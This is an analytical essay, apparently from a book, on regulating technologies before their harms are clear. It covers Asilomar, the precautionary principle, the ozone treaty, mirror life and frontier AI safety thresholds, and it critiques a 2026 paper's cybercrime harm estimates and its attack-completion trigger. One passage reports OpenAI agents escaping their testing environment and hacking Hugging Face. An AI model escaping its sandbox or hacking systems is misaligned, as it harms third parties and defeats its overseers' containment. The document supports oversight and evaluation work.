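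The case shows that people with no training in a subject can learn enough to reach a sensible decision about it if they have months to study it and can question both sides. It is weaker evidence that they can catch the experts' mistakes. The board accepted the NIH containment levels in the same month that NIH's own committee began work on lowering them. But the board's additions protected technicians, who faced the danger first and had no say at Asilomar. Later evidence about *E. coli* did not make those additions a mistake.

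### Prevention or overreaction

By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant DNA clones in thousands of laboratories, and Talbot reported that no actual hazard had appeared. As with the Year 2000 fault, this could mean either that the precautions worked or that there was never anything to fear. Fredrickson, who defended the conference, thought that nobody should judge it by the lack of accidents.

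As with the early reactors, a clean record can't rule out rare disasters. A million experiments that each had a one-in-a-million chance of starting an epidemic would have a 37 per cent chance of starting none.

The period after NIH relaxed the rules is more informative. If strict containment had been preventing frequent accidents with K-12, some should have appeared once scientists moved that work to simpler laboratories. None had by 1983. This counts against the claim that Asilomar prevented serious harm from the ordinary experiments, but it does not bear on work with smallpox or toxin genes, which scientists did not move to ordinary laboratories.

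Whether it was an overreaction depends on the decision. I think the 1974 pause was clearly justified, because it lasted only seven months, covered two types of experiment and gave people time to think. The strict rules of 1976 are harder to judge. Scientists had already presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 was poor at passing on its plasmids, but they knew very little about what animal genes would do inside it. The delay after Falmouth is the hardest to defend, because by then the experts had the evidence and the rules stayed the same. Fredrickson, who was defending his own decision, argued that without federal guidelines cities might have banned the research outright, and he may be right.

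### Back to Asilomar in 2025

In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for four days to mark the anniversary of the 1975 meeting and discuss the future of biotechnology. Global Young Academy's *GYA Executive Committee members revisit the "Spirit of Asilomar"* reports that artists, policymakers and people from industry joined the researchers. It also notes that many people praised the 1975 meeting as responsible self-regulation, while others thought it excluded the public. One participant, Abugu (2025), left convinced that ethics, equity and human values should be central to biotechnology.

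The participants issued 27 statements, called "entreaties", rather than a single set of rules. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes them as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public. Some deal with mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules) and the risks of combining AI with biotechnology. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* says at least 30 participants had to sign an entreaty before it could be published. That is about a tenth of those present, so an entreaty can't be read as the meeting's verdict on AI or on the 1975 model.

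Before the meeting ended, civil society groups and some scientists challenged the democratic legitimacy of any proposals from it and insisted in an open statement that scientists must not regulate themselves (GMWatch, *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*, 2025).

The original model would be difficult to repeat even with a better choice of participants. In 1975 NIH paid for much of the research and could require compliance with its rules as a condition of funding. Inf'OGM (2025), a French site critical of genetic engineering, points out that private companies now do far more of the work in biotechnology. Private companies also build the leading AI systems. One theme of the 2025 meeting was biotechnology meant for use in bodies and in the open environment. The 1976 guidelines dealt with such uses by banning the release of altered organisms, which was easy to accept because there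 were no commercial products of that kind yet.

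## Acting before the harm is visible

The ban on releasing altered organisms was easy to impose in 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health knew very little about what a released organism would do. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, thought that having control and lacking knowledge usually go together in this way. His argument, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), has two premises and a conclusion:

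- While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do.
- By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.
- People therefore try to control a technology either before they know what to control or after they have lost most of their power over it.

Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on, and the technology is hard to control by the time they are apparent. Leaded petrol, one of his own examples, supports the second premise better than the first. American drivers first bought it in 1923, and by 1925 public health specialists were warning the US Surgeon General that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in cities. They could not prove this, and they did not foresee how large the harm would be. The Ethyl Corporation, which supplied the lead additive,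 suspended sales in May 1925 but resumed them in 1926, after the Surgeon General's committee found no grounds for a ban. Refineries and car makers built their equipment around the fuel, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021.

Researchers can also remove some early ignorance through experiments. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose testing technologies that do not exist yet by putting volunteers in a simulated future and recording what they do. From 2016, they and their colleagues asked people whom a driverless car should protect in an unavoidable crash. People wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy one that put its passengers first. One version of the experiment collected over 40 million decisions, years before driverless taxis were common in San Francisco. Such experiments can show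 how people might react to a technology, although volunteers may behave differently once it is real. Because they study behavior, they would not have revealed physical harms such as the effect of lead on the brain.

Technologies also vary in how entrenched they are, and they are hardest to control when people depend on them, have no substitute, and cannot remove the harm without giving them up. When doctors linked the sedative thalidomide to birth defects in 1961, most manufacturers withdrew it within months, because patients could take something else. Airlines had no substitute for aircraft, but regulators and engineers could make flying safer without abolishing it. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, put the chance of a fatal crash at 1 in 25,000 per departure in the United States and Canada in 1959. In recent years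 it has been about 1 in 29 million in the United States and the EU. Regulation was only one cause of the improvement.

As Eguiluz and colleagues point out, Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He had little faith in better forecasts and instead advised people to choose technologies and policies they could still change after discovering a mistake. This is easier if mistakes show up quickly, if changing course is cheap, and if little else depends on the original decision. In the town with the chemical plant, his advice favours a five-year permit over a forty-year one, and several small production units over one large one. The council could also make the company set aside enough money to dismantle the plant, so that closing it remains affordable.

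A company with a five-year permit will invest less or ask for something in return for the flexibility it gives the council. That flexibility doesn't help when a single mistake is permanent, because revoking a permit doesn't remove a compound that has already reached the groundwater.

### The precautionary principle

Governments that act on a suspected harm often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. The best-known weak form is in the Rio Declaration, which countries adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one bad argument for delay, but almost everyone can agree with it because it leaves open how much evidence is enough and what a government must do.

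The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. Under the UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982), an activity should not go ahead if people do not fully understand its possible harms.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. During the swine flu alarm of 1976, nobody fully understood the side effects of vaccinating an entire country or what the virus would do to an unvaccinated one, so the principle would have forbidden both giving the vaccine and holding it back. Applying the principle only to actions would permit holding the vaccine back, even though a death from flu is as serious as a death from a vaccine. Sunstein thinks people overlook the contradiction because they apply the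 principle only to the dangers they have in mind. For example, someone afraid of nuclear power may invoke it against a reactor and forget the smoke from the coal plant that would replace it.

The philosopher Daniel Steel defends the precautionary principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) by adding two requirements. Consistency means the standard of evidence used to justify a precaution must also apply to the harm the precaution could do. Proportionality means the more plausible and serious the threat, the stronger the precaution may be.

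Suppose a government closes reactors because there is credible evidence that an accident could kill a thousand people. If there is equally credible evidence that burning coal instead would kill a thousand, closing the reactors is inconsistent, and the government has to find another precaution, such as better emergency pumps. The proposal to stockpile the swine flu vaccine would probably have met both requirements, because storing it put nobody at risk.

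Steel's requirements remove the contradiction, but someone still has to decide what counts as credible evidence. A very low standard brings back the paralysis, because people can find a credible danger in every option, while a very high one means waiting until the harm is proven. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. When nobody can estimate the probabilities, he thinks governments should pay for a margin of safety against the worst outcomes, after considering its cost and any new dangers it creates.

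### Buying a filter or waiting for a study

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5 per cent chance that the plant's new compound is poisoning the river. A £10 million filter would stop the compound completely. A study will settle the question in two years.

The best choice depends on whether the river would recover. If it would, two years of pollution cost the town £20 million, and the council can still buy the filter afterwards, bringing the total to £30 million. If the compound never breaks down, two years of discharge permanently ruin the fishery and the water supply, which costs £400 million, and buying the filter later is useless.

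| Choice | Cost if the risk is real (5%) | Cost if it is not (95%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the filter now | £10 million | £10 million | £10 million |
| Wait, and the river can recover | £30 million | £0 | £1.5 million |
| Wait, and the damage is permanent | £400 million | £0 | £20 million |

The council should wait if the river can recover and buy the filter if the damage is permanent, even though the chance of harm is the same in both cases. It doesn't need an exact probability to choose, because buying the filter is cheaper than waiting whenever the chance of harm is above one in three for recoverable damage, or above one in forty for permanent damage.

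The council may also be able to rent a filter for £1 million a year until the study reports, then buy one only if the compound proves harmful. This would cost £12 million if the risk is real and £2 million if it is not, so the expected cost is £2.5 million, which is £7.5 million less than buying at once and makes renting better than either of the other options. The saving depends on the study. Without it, the council would have spent £2 million on rent and still not know whether to buy.

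A poor study could make this option worse than buying the filter at once. Even if the study never raised a false alarm, the expected cost would be £6.4 million if it missed one real hazard in five and £10.3 million if it missed two in five.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that a government has an extra reason to delay an irreversible choice, such as flooding a valley for a reservoir, if it expects to learn more about the value of what would be lost. The same reasoning can count against regulation, since a town can't recover the money it spends on a filter, and an industry that moves abroad to escape a ban may never return. Regulators therefore need to know which mistake would be harder to undo, and whether they will have the results of further study before the damage is done.

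### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. Sunlight then breaks them apart and releases chlorine, each atom of which can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone caused by CFCs, but chemists had studied the main reactions in the laboratory. Because CFCs stay in the air for decades, if governments waited until the damage was visible, it would last for a long time.

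The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Manufacturers had cheap alternatives, and many shoppers had already stopped buying the cans. A few other countries took similar steps, but companies everywhere went on using CFCs in refrigeration and foam.

Then the case for doing more seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the world's ozone. By 1984 its estimate had fallen to 2 to 4 per cent.

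In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". The models covered reactions between gases, but the hole depended on reactions on the surfaces of particles in polar clouds. Software for an American satellite had flagged similar readings as probable errors.

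Scientists disagreed about whether chlorine, winds or solar activity had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. On 16 September 1987, before they had settled the question, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. The industrialised countries agreed to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Two weeks after the signing, researchers who had flown instruments into the hole announced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible.

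Halving emissions would not have stopped chlorine from building up, because the gases last so long. But the negotiators had made the treaty easy to correct. From 1990, panels of experts had to assess the science and the available alternatives at least every four years. A two-thirds majority that included enough of the main users could then tighten the limits on gases already covered, and the new limits would bind every member without a new treaty. In 1990 the members agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrialised countries to 1996. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. In 2022 the treaty's scientific panel expected ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over the Antarctic by about 2066.

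Molina and Rowland were right about the hazard, although nobody foresaw where or how quickly the worst damage would appear. A treaty permanently tied to the 1979 or 1984 estimate would have been badly wrong. Regular reviews let governments act on an uncertain estimate and replace it later.

Few technologies are as easy to control as CFCs. A small number of companies made most of them and could develop substitutes, and instruments could measure both the gases and the ozone. Even so, some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and the members of the Montreal Protocol had to agree to limit them in 2016.

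### Mirror life

Companies had sold CFCs for over forty years before anyone suspected the ozone problem. Biologists are trying to appraise the hazard of mirror life, the hypothetical organisms discussed at the 2025 Asilomar meeting, before anyone has made it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating such organisms. They thought natural defences might fail to recognise a mirror organism, so if one escaped, people might be unable to stop it from spreading and doing irreversible harm.

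The warning is more credible because of who signed it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists once considered mirror organisms a long-term goal. According to *biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post from the month of the warning, most of those involved were sceptical at first. One signatory, the geneticist George Church, had said in 2010 that mirror germs could not infect people. Experts who give up their own project are less likely to exaggerate for their own benefit, though they can still be mistaken.

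Biologists had raised the danger of mirror life in 1992. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation still awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Nobody appears to be trying now. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) gives an expert estimate of 10 to 30 years before anyone could succeed. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026), which covers a meeting of biologists in Singapore, suggests that AI and other advances could shorten that time.

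Official bodies have made many recommendations since 2024, but few are binding. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, but as of February 2026, Ireland saw no sign of one. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that suppliers screen customers who order certain materials and tools.

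One of the statements from the 2025 Asilomar meeting opposes creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". This is the strong form of the precautionary principle, but Sunstein's objection has little force here. Nobody uses mirror organisms, and researchers could still make mirror-image molecules for medicine, so giving up the organisms would sacrifice little and create no obvious new danger. The warning rests mostly on a plausible mechanism, which would be weak support for a burdensome measure but is enough to justify a ban on making something nobody needs.

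Scientists disagree more about the work that might lead to such an organism. Villpress' *Mirror Life Research Sparks Global Debate Over Risks and Benefits* describes a conference in Manchester where nearly everyone agreed that creating whole mirror cells would be highly risky, but attendees disagreed about how far to restrict related research. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that scientists could at least agree not to do research that leads directly to mirror life. That would postpone the harder decision about where to limit related research.

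Some scientists think the fears about mirror life are overstated. The molecular biologist Ting Zhu argued this in *Nature* in 2025 and warned against holding back exploratory research. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a study suggesting that a mirror organism might find it much harder to survive in the wild than some warnings assume. Opponents of the research reply that a lower chance of survival is little comfort if being wrong could have such severe consequences.

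More evidence would help. Fady's centre has drawn up questions that scientists could investigate through experiments that wouldn't bring anyone closer to making the organism. If the results show that natural defences would cope, governments could relax any ban and would have lost very little.

It is still unclear who would decide when binding rules are needed. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, finds that many of the people involved think it is too early for such rules. She wants them to say which signs would change their minds and who is responsible for watching for those signs.

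### The evidence dilemma in AI

Frontier AI is already in use, and some officials think the easiest time to control it has passed. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports a speech that Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, gave to the UN General Assembly in September 2026. He said it was "too late to call for a halt", because of rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. But he also proposed testing before release and limits on what autonomous systems may do, so he evidently thinks governments can still control the technology.

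The international reports led by Yoshua Bengio describe the problem of timing as an "evidence dilemma". In the 2025 version, early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting might leave society unprepared, or could even make the risk impossible to reduce if, for example, AI abilities suddenly leapt ahead. According to Xavier's summary of the 2026 version in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), acting too early may entrench weak or badly judged measures, while waiting for fuller evidence may expose people to serious harm. Bengio's group is thus concerned about entrenched rules as well as the entrenched technology that worried Collingridge. The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, also used the term "evidence dilemma" in July 2026.

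The difficulty of the dilemma depends on what counts as evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom asked academics for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed a California bill on frontier AI. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argue that evidence includes more than harms already observed. Policymakers can also use theory, simulations, comparisons with other industries, and adversarial tests, which deliberately try to make a system fail. For example, they argue, nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

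Prediction is usually harder than that example suggests. The physicists who built the first bomb had measured the reactions involved and had a good theory of them. Yet before the first test in 1945, their bets on the size of the explosion ranged from nothing to 45,000 tons of TNT. AI researchers have no theory nearly as good, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that the scientific foundations of modern AI are immature. Reasoning and laboratory tests can therefore show that a harm is possible, but they are less useful for estimating how likely or how large it is.

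The historical comparisons are also limited. Bommasani and colleagues describe how early technical choices shaped the internet for decades, how tobacco companies suppressed research, and how energy companies' internal documents discussed the dangers of climate change. They say they do not assume AI companies have the same motives. Because the harms from tobacco and fossil fuels were real, these cases cannot show how often an early fear turns out to be mistaken.

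The recommendations do not depend much on either kind of argument. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on particular bills but favoured measures that produce more evidence, such as publishing safety information, protecting whistleblowers, giving outside testers access, and collecting incident reports. If the fears prove exaggerated, these measures will have imposed little burden, and their results will help show that the fears were exaggerated.

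Evidence about AI has also been arriving quickly. Bommasani and colleagues found growing evidence, between their draft in March 2025 and the final text in June, that AI could help novices with weapons and that people might lose control of it. In September 2026, leaders from Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries called for international oversight and pointed to recent cases of AI systems going rogue. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the example of OpenAI agents that had escaped their testing environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, an online store of AI software. Rules against unauthorised hacking by AI agents therefore now address something that has happened, but rules meant to prevent human extinction still rest largely on conjecture.

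Opponents of early regulation think conjecture is a poor basis for law. The US government's AI Action Plan (2025), as quoted by Eguiluz and colleagues, warns against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". One argument for this view is that mistaken rules are hard to remove. American law kept the warning label on saccharin until 2000, long after scientists had good reason to think the rat experiments behind it did not apply to people. AI rules can also become outdated quickly. Xavier points out that many recent gains came from methods applied after a system's initial training, or from using more computing power while it works on a question. A rule based only on the scale of initial training would miss these gains.

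Another argument is that rules favour large companies. A compliance cost of $2 million a year would be 20 per cent of revenue for a firm that earns $10 million and 0.02 per cent for one that earns $10 billion. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers, and Google's relative share grew. This argument is weaker against rules that apply only to the largest AI developers, although such rules would miss a dangerous system built by a small developer.

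Eguiluz and colleagues reply that regulation supports innovation, and cite medicines and aviation, where strict rules made people more willing to trust the products. But many of those rules followed disasters, so they support learning from harm more than acting before it. For example, the United States tightened its drug laws in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe abnormalities in over 10,000 babies around the world.

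Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed the application to sell thalidomide in the United States, kept asking the company for more evidence of safety before anyone had told her about birth defects. Her refusal to approve the drug spared most American families from these defects. She didn't have to guess what the harm would be, because companies had to show that any new drug was safe before selling it. Her refusal was also easy to reverse, since she could have approved the drug as soon as the evidence was good enough.

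Legislators can make an AI rule easier to reverse by having it expire after a few years unless they vote to renew it. The opponents' arguments would then apply mainly to rules that are expensive to obey from the start. But neither an expiry date nor a duty to report incidents helps against a harm that comes suddenly and can't be undone.

Xavier proposes that governments agree in advance on conditional rules for uncertain dangers. The rules would automatically trigger stricter limits on access, an independent review or a suspension if an AI system showed a particular ability or a particular kind of incident occurred. Officials would revisit the rules every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the scheme, and it would protect people only if someone detected the ability before the system caused harm.

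## Thresholds for frontier AI

Xavier's conditional rules would take effect when an AI system showed a particular ability, so legislators would have to say which ability and how much of it. AI developers already write rules like this for themselves. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as HSE's limit of a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death for a member of the public.

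### Seoul and California

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, made voluntary safety commitments. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had signed by February 2025. According to the text in the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the companies would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and assess whether their systems had crossed them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that they also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment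 to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The companies' promise describes a risk threshold in words but gives no number, and each company sets its own threshold. California's SB 53 (2025) has since put some numbers into law, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Jackson and colleagues note that developers must publish risk assessments and safety measures tied to this definition.

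The figures in California's SB 53 set how severe an event has to be, but the law gives no figure for how likely it may be. Few people would treat a one-in-ten chance of killing 51 people the same as a one-in-a-billion chance. A risk threshold needs both a severity and a likelihood, so someone else has to decide what likelihood is acceptable.

### Why developers test for abilities

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD article on the AI Action Summit, cites this limit but reports that participants saw difficulties in setting similar ones for frontier AI. Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers have no long record of failures to work from.

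Most developers use capability thresholds instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls them an "effective compromise" in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The Forum acknowledges that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk, but says it is much easier to measure. Capability is also a better proxy than the amount of computing power used to train a system, another common trigger.

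The drawback of this compromise is that the same ability can carry very different risks. A system that could help a burglar open any lock is a small danger on one locked-down office computer and a large one on a billion phones, but its test score is the same. Jackson and colleagues argue that testing abilities in isolation can lead developers to underestimate or overestimate the risk, because the harm also depends on who attacks, what they want and how well the targets defend themselves.

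Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (a paper with the same title as the OECD article), propose using both kinds of threshold in three steps:

1. The company decides how much risk would be too much.
2. It uses that limit to help work out which abilities would be too dangerous.
3. It bases its decisions mainly on whether a system has those abilities.

An AI company can translate a limit on risk into a capability threshold that testers can check, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission translated its goals for deaths into a limit on core damage that engineers could check. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 criminal groups a year try to cause a billion-dollar disruption, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. At least one then succeeds in about 2 per cent of years, and ministers will accept an increase of one percentage point. Analysts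 estimate that an AI system able to plan such an attack would raise each group's chance to 1.4 in 1,000, which adds 0.8 points. A system that could also carry out the attack would raise it to 2 in 1,000, which adds about 2 points. The company therefore sets its threshold at the ability to carry out attacks, and testers only have to look for that ability.

The threshold's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind it. If the planning system also drew in another 20 groups, it would add about 3.5 points, and the company would have released it anyway. Koessler and colleagues recommend relying on capability thresholds for now because risk estimates are so unreliable. They think risk thresholds should play a more direct part if the estimates improve, and they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the risk limit.

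### Three companies' rules

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to do the middle step for the whole industry, starting from the published policies of three leading developers. The table paraphrases those policies as they stood in July, when the paper appeared.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold. An earlier policy put off setting one, and the policy of February 2026 dropped the category | The system helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: it automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for usable software flaws. Critical: it does much harder versions of this with little or no human guidance |
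| Chemical and biological weapons | CB-1: it significantly helps people with basic technical training to cause a catastrophe. CB-2: it significantly helps expert teams to cause one far worse than COVID-19 | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | High: it gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: it helps experts create new ones, or does the work without people |
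| Automated AI research | AI progress runs at twice the expected rate, plausibly because of automation | AI makes progress accelerate "substantially" | A generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold concerns harm and OpenAI's concerns ability, so a system could cross one without crossing the other. It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a system has crossed a threshold, because the companies rely on private tests. Anterola and colleagues worry that a company with strict rules will come under pressure to match the company with the weakest rules. They want a common minimum standard that is measured the same way across companies and that any company could exceed.

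### A formula for cybercrime

For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected yearly harm as

attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

AI's contribution is the harm with AI minus the harm without it. This contribution is then multiplied by a factor that reflects how openly the developer releases the system.

One example estimates the harm from ransomware attacks on large companies. It assumes that, without AI, there are 50,000 attempts a year and that half succeed, causing $4 million of harm each, or $100 billion in total. It also assumes that AI adds 10 per cent more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60 per cent of these succeed. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

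This estimate includes only the harm from new attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50 to 60 per cent, the authors' formula would give $32 billion of additional harm, because 55,000 attempts at 60 per cent would do $132 billion of harm in total. The authors assume that existing criminals gain nothing from the technology, which makes their estimate too low on this point.

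They repeat the calculation for ten types of attack, using the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. The total is $67.9 billion a year if the public can access the model through the developer's servers. About $50 billion of that comes from mass crime such as password theft and fraudulent emails. The table shows how the total changes with access.

| Who can use the model | Factor | Added harm per year |
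|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and alter it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Exposure would have to fall to 1/67.9, or about 1.5 per cent, of its level under public access for the added harm to stay below $1 billion. The developer could try to do this by checking customers' identities, watching for misuse and guarding the model against theft.

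Nearly all the inputs are the authors' own guesses, which they call "author-calibrated priors". One exception is the starting figure of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, which comes from a separate study with a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 1.5 per cent becomes 7.4 per cent at the bottom of that range and 0.7 per cent at the top. The authors then chose attempts, success rates and costs for the ten types of attack so that they added up to $500 billion. They also chose the factors for access without measurements, so the table shows how well vetting customers would have to work, but not that vetting is enough.

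The chance that Mythos Preview breaks into a large company is also uncertain. The paper uses a figure of 60 per cent, taken from a test on a simulated network. It also multiplies estimates for each phase of such an attack, as in a fault tree analysis, and gets 8.4 per cent. The paper reports this difference but does not resolve it. The difference matters less than one might expect, because the lower figure would only reduce the total to about $52 billion.

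Anterola and colleagues also leave out defence, though AI can help companies find and repair flaws before attackers use them. If AI defences stopped all the extra mass crime, about $18 billion would remain. They conclude that the harm from public access exceeds $1 billion whatever the starting figure. But they varied the starting figure across its whole range and did not do the same for the number of extra attempts. If AI added between 0.03 and 0.3 per cent to the various types of attack, instead of 2 to 20 per cent, the total would be $1 billion.

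### A yearly total and a single incident

The paper takes its $1 billion limit from SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, whereas its $67.9 billion is a yearly total over millions of crimes. The paper acknowledges this mismatch and calls the figure only an order-of-magnitude reference, but the mismatch changes the result a great deal.

As a yearly total, $1 billion is a very strict limit. It is 0.2 per cent of the assumed cost of cybercrime, so any tool that made cybercrime slightly more common would exceed it. Cryptocurrency, which made ransoms much easier to collect, would surely have exceeded it.

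A fairer comparison with SB 53 would count only attacks that each cause over $1 billion in damage. In the authors' model, attacks on critical infrastructure and on whole countries are the only two of the ten types that cause that much on average. With these inputs, public access to the AI model would add about 0.0026 successful attacks of these two types a year, or one every 380 years. The same inputs can make public access look 68 times too dangerous under a different comparison.

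Neither number is reliable. The model assumes that about seven attacks costing $3 billion or more already succeed every year without AI, which is hard to reconcile with the public record. But even with perfect inputs, a regulator would have to choose between the two measures, just as someone setting a limit on deaths at a chemical plant must decide whether many small accidents count as much as a large one. SB 53 is about catastrophes, so the count of billion-dollar attacks is closer to its purpose. Fraud that costs thousands of people $10,000 each is also worth preventing, but a cost-benefit analysis would suit it better.

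### Testing the proposed trigger

The proposed trigger for a developer to add safeguards is its system's ability to complete an entire 32-step attack on a simulated company network, not the dollar figure. Each run has a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. No model had completed the attack before 2026.

| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
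|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues calculate a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the results reasonably well. They apply the trigger only if the bottom of that range is above zero, so that the verdict does not depend on one lucky run.

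Requiring the bottom of the range to be above zero is the same as counting any success, so it gives no protection against luck. The bottom of the range is exactly zero with no successes, 0.25 per cent with one success in ten runs, and 0.0025 per cent with one in 1,000. A single success always puts it above zero, because a system that never succeeds could not have produced one.

Chance can then decide whether a system triggers the rule. In a ten-run test, a system that succeeds in 1 per cent of runs has about a 10 per cent chance of triggering it, while one that succeeds in 5 per cent has about a 60 per cent chance of not triggering it.

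A working version of the rule would require the bottom of the range to exceed some rate above zero. If that rate were 5 per cent, a model would need three successes in ten runs, so Mythos Preview would trigger the rule and GPT-5.5 would not. The authors avoided such a number because they would have had to defend it. But the number of runs also sets a threshold, though a less visible one. A ten-run test is more likely than not to catch a system only if its true success rate is above about 7 per cent, while for a 100-run test the figure is 0.7 per cent. The authors say testers should fix the number of runs in advance, but not what it should be.

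There is still a good case for acting on a single success. The burden of extra safeguards may be much smaller than the harm from missing a dangerous system, and one complete attack shows that the system can carry one out. The rule should specify that one success is enough and give the number of runs. It should also explain how the token limit relates to what an attacker could afford, since models succeed more often with larger token budgets and tests have found no point at which this stops.

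The trigger also has little connection with the harm formula. The authors estimate that a model that never completes the attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year under public access, because mass crime does not require that ability. That is fifty times their reference figure, yet the model passes their test. They reply that the trigger does not depend on the dollar calculation. But Koessler and colleagues proposed using the risk limit to set the capability threshold, and a trigger independent of that calculation does not do this.

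A threshold set at full completion of the attack gives little warning. Opus 4.6 got halfway through the attack in February, and two other models finished it in April. A second, lower threshold based on the average number of steps completed could work like the alert value for Dutch dikes and give developers time to prepare.

### No figure for biology

The same formula applies to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars. Anterola and colleagues could not find defensible numbers for it. Almost no sophisticated attacks have occurred in modern times, so nobody can check estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm.

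Laboratory tests do not fill the gap. A search found no test that met all three conditions: current models had not already mastered it, several companies accepted it, and it covered an attack from beginning to end. Models now most easily pass tests of written knowledge, but a lack of knowledge may not be what stops an attacker.

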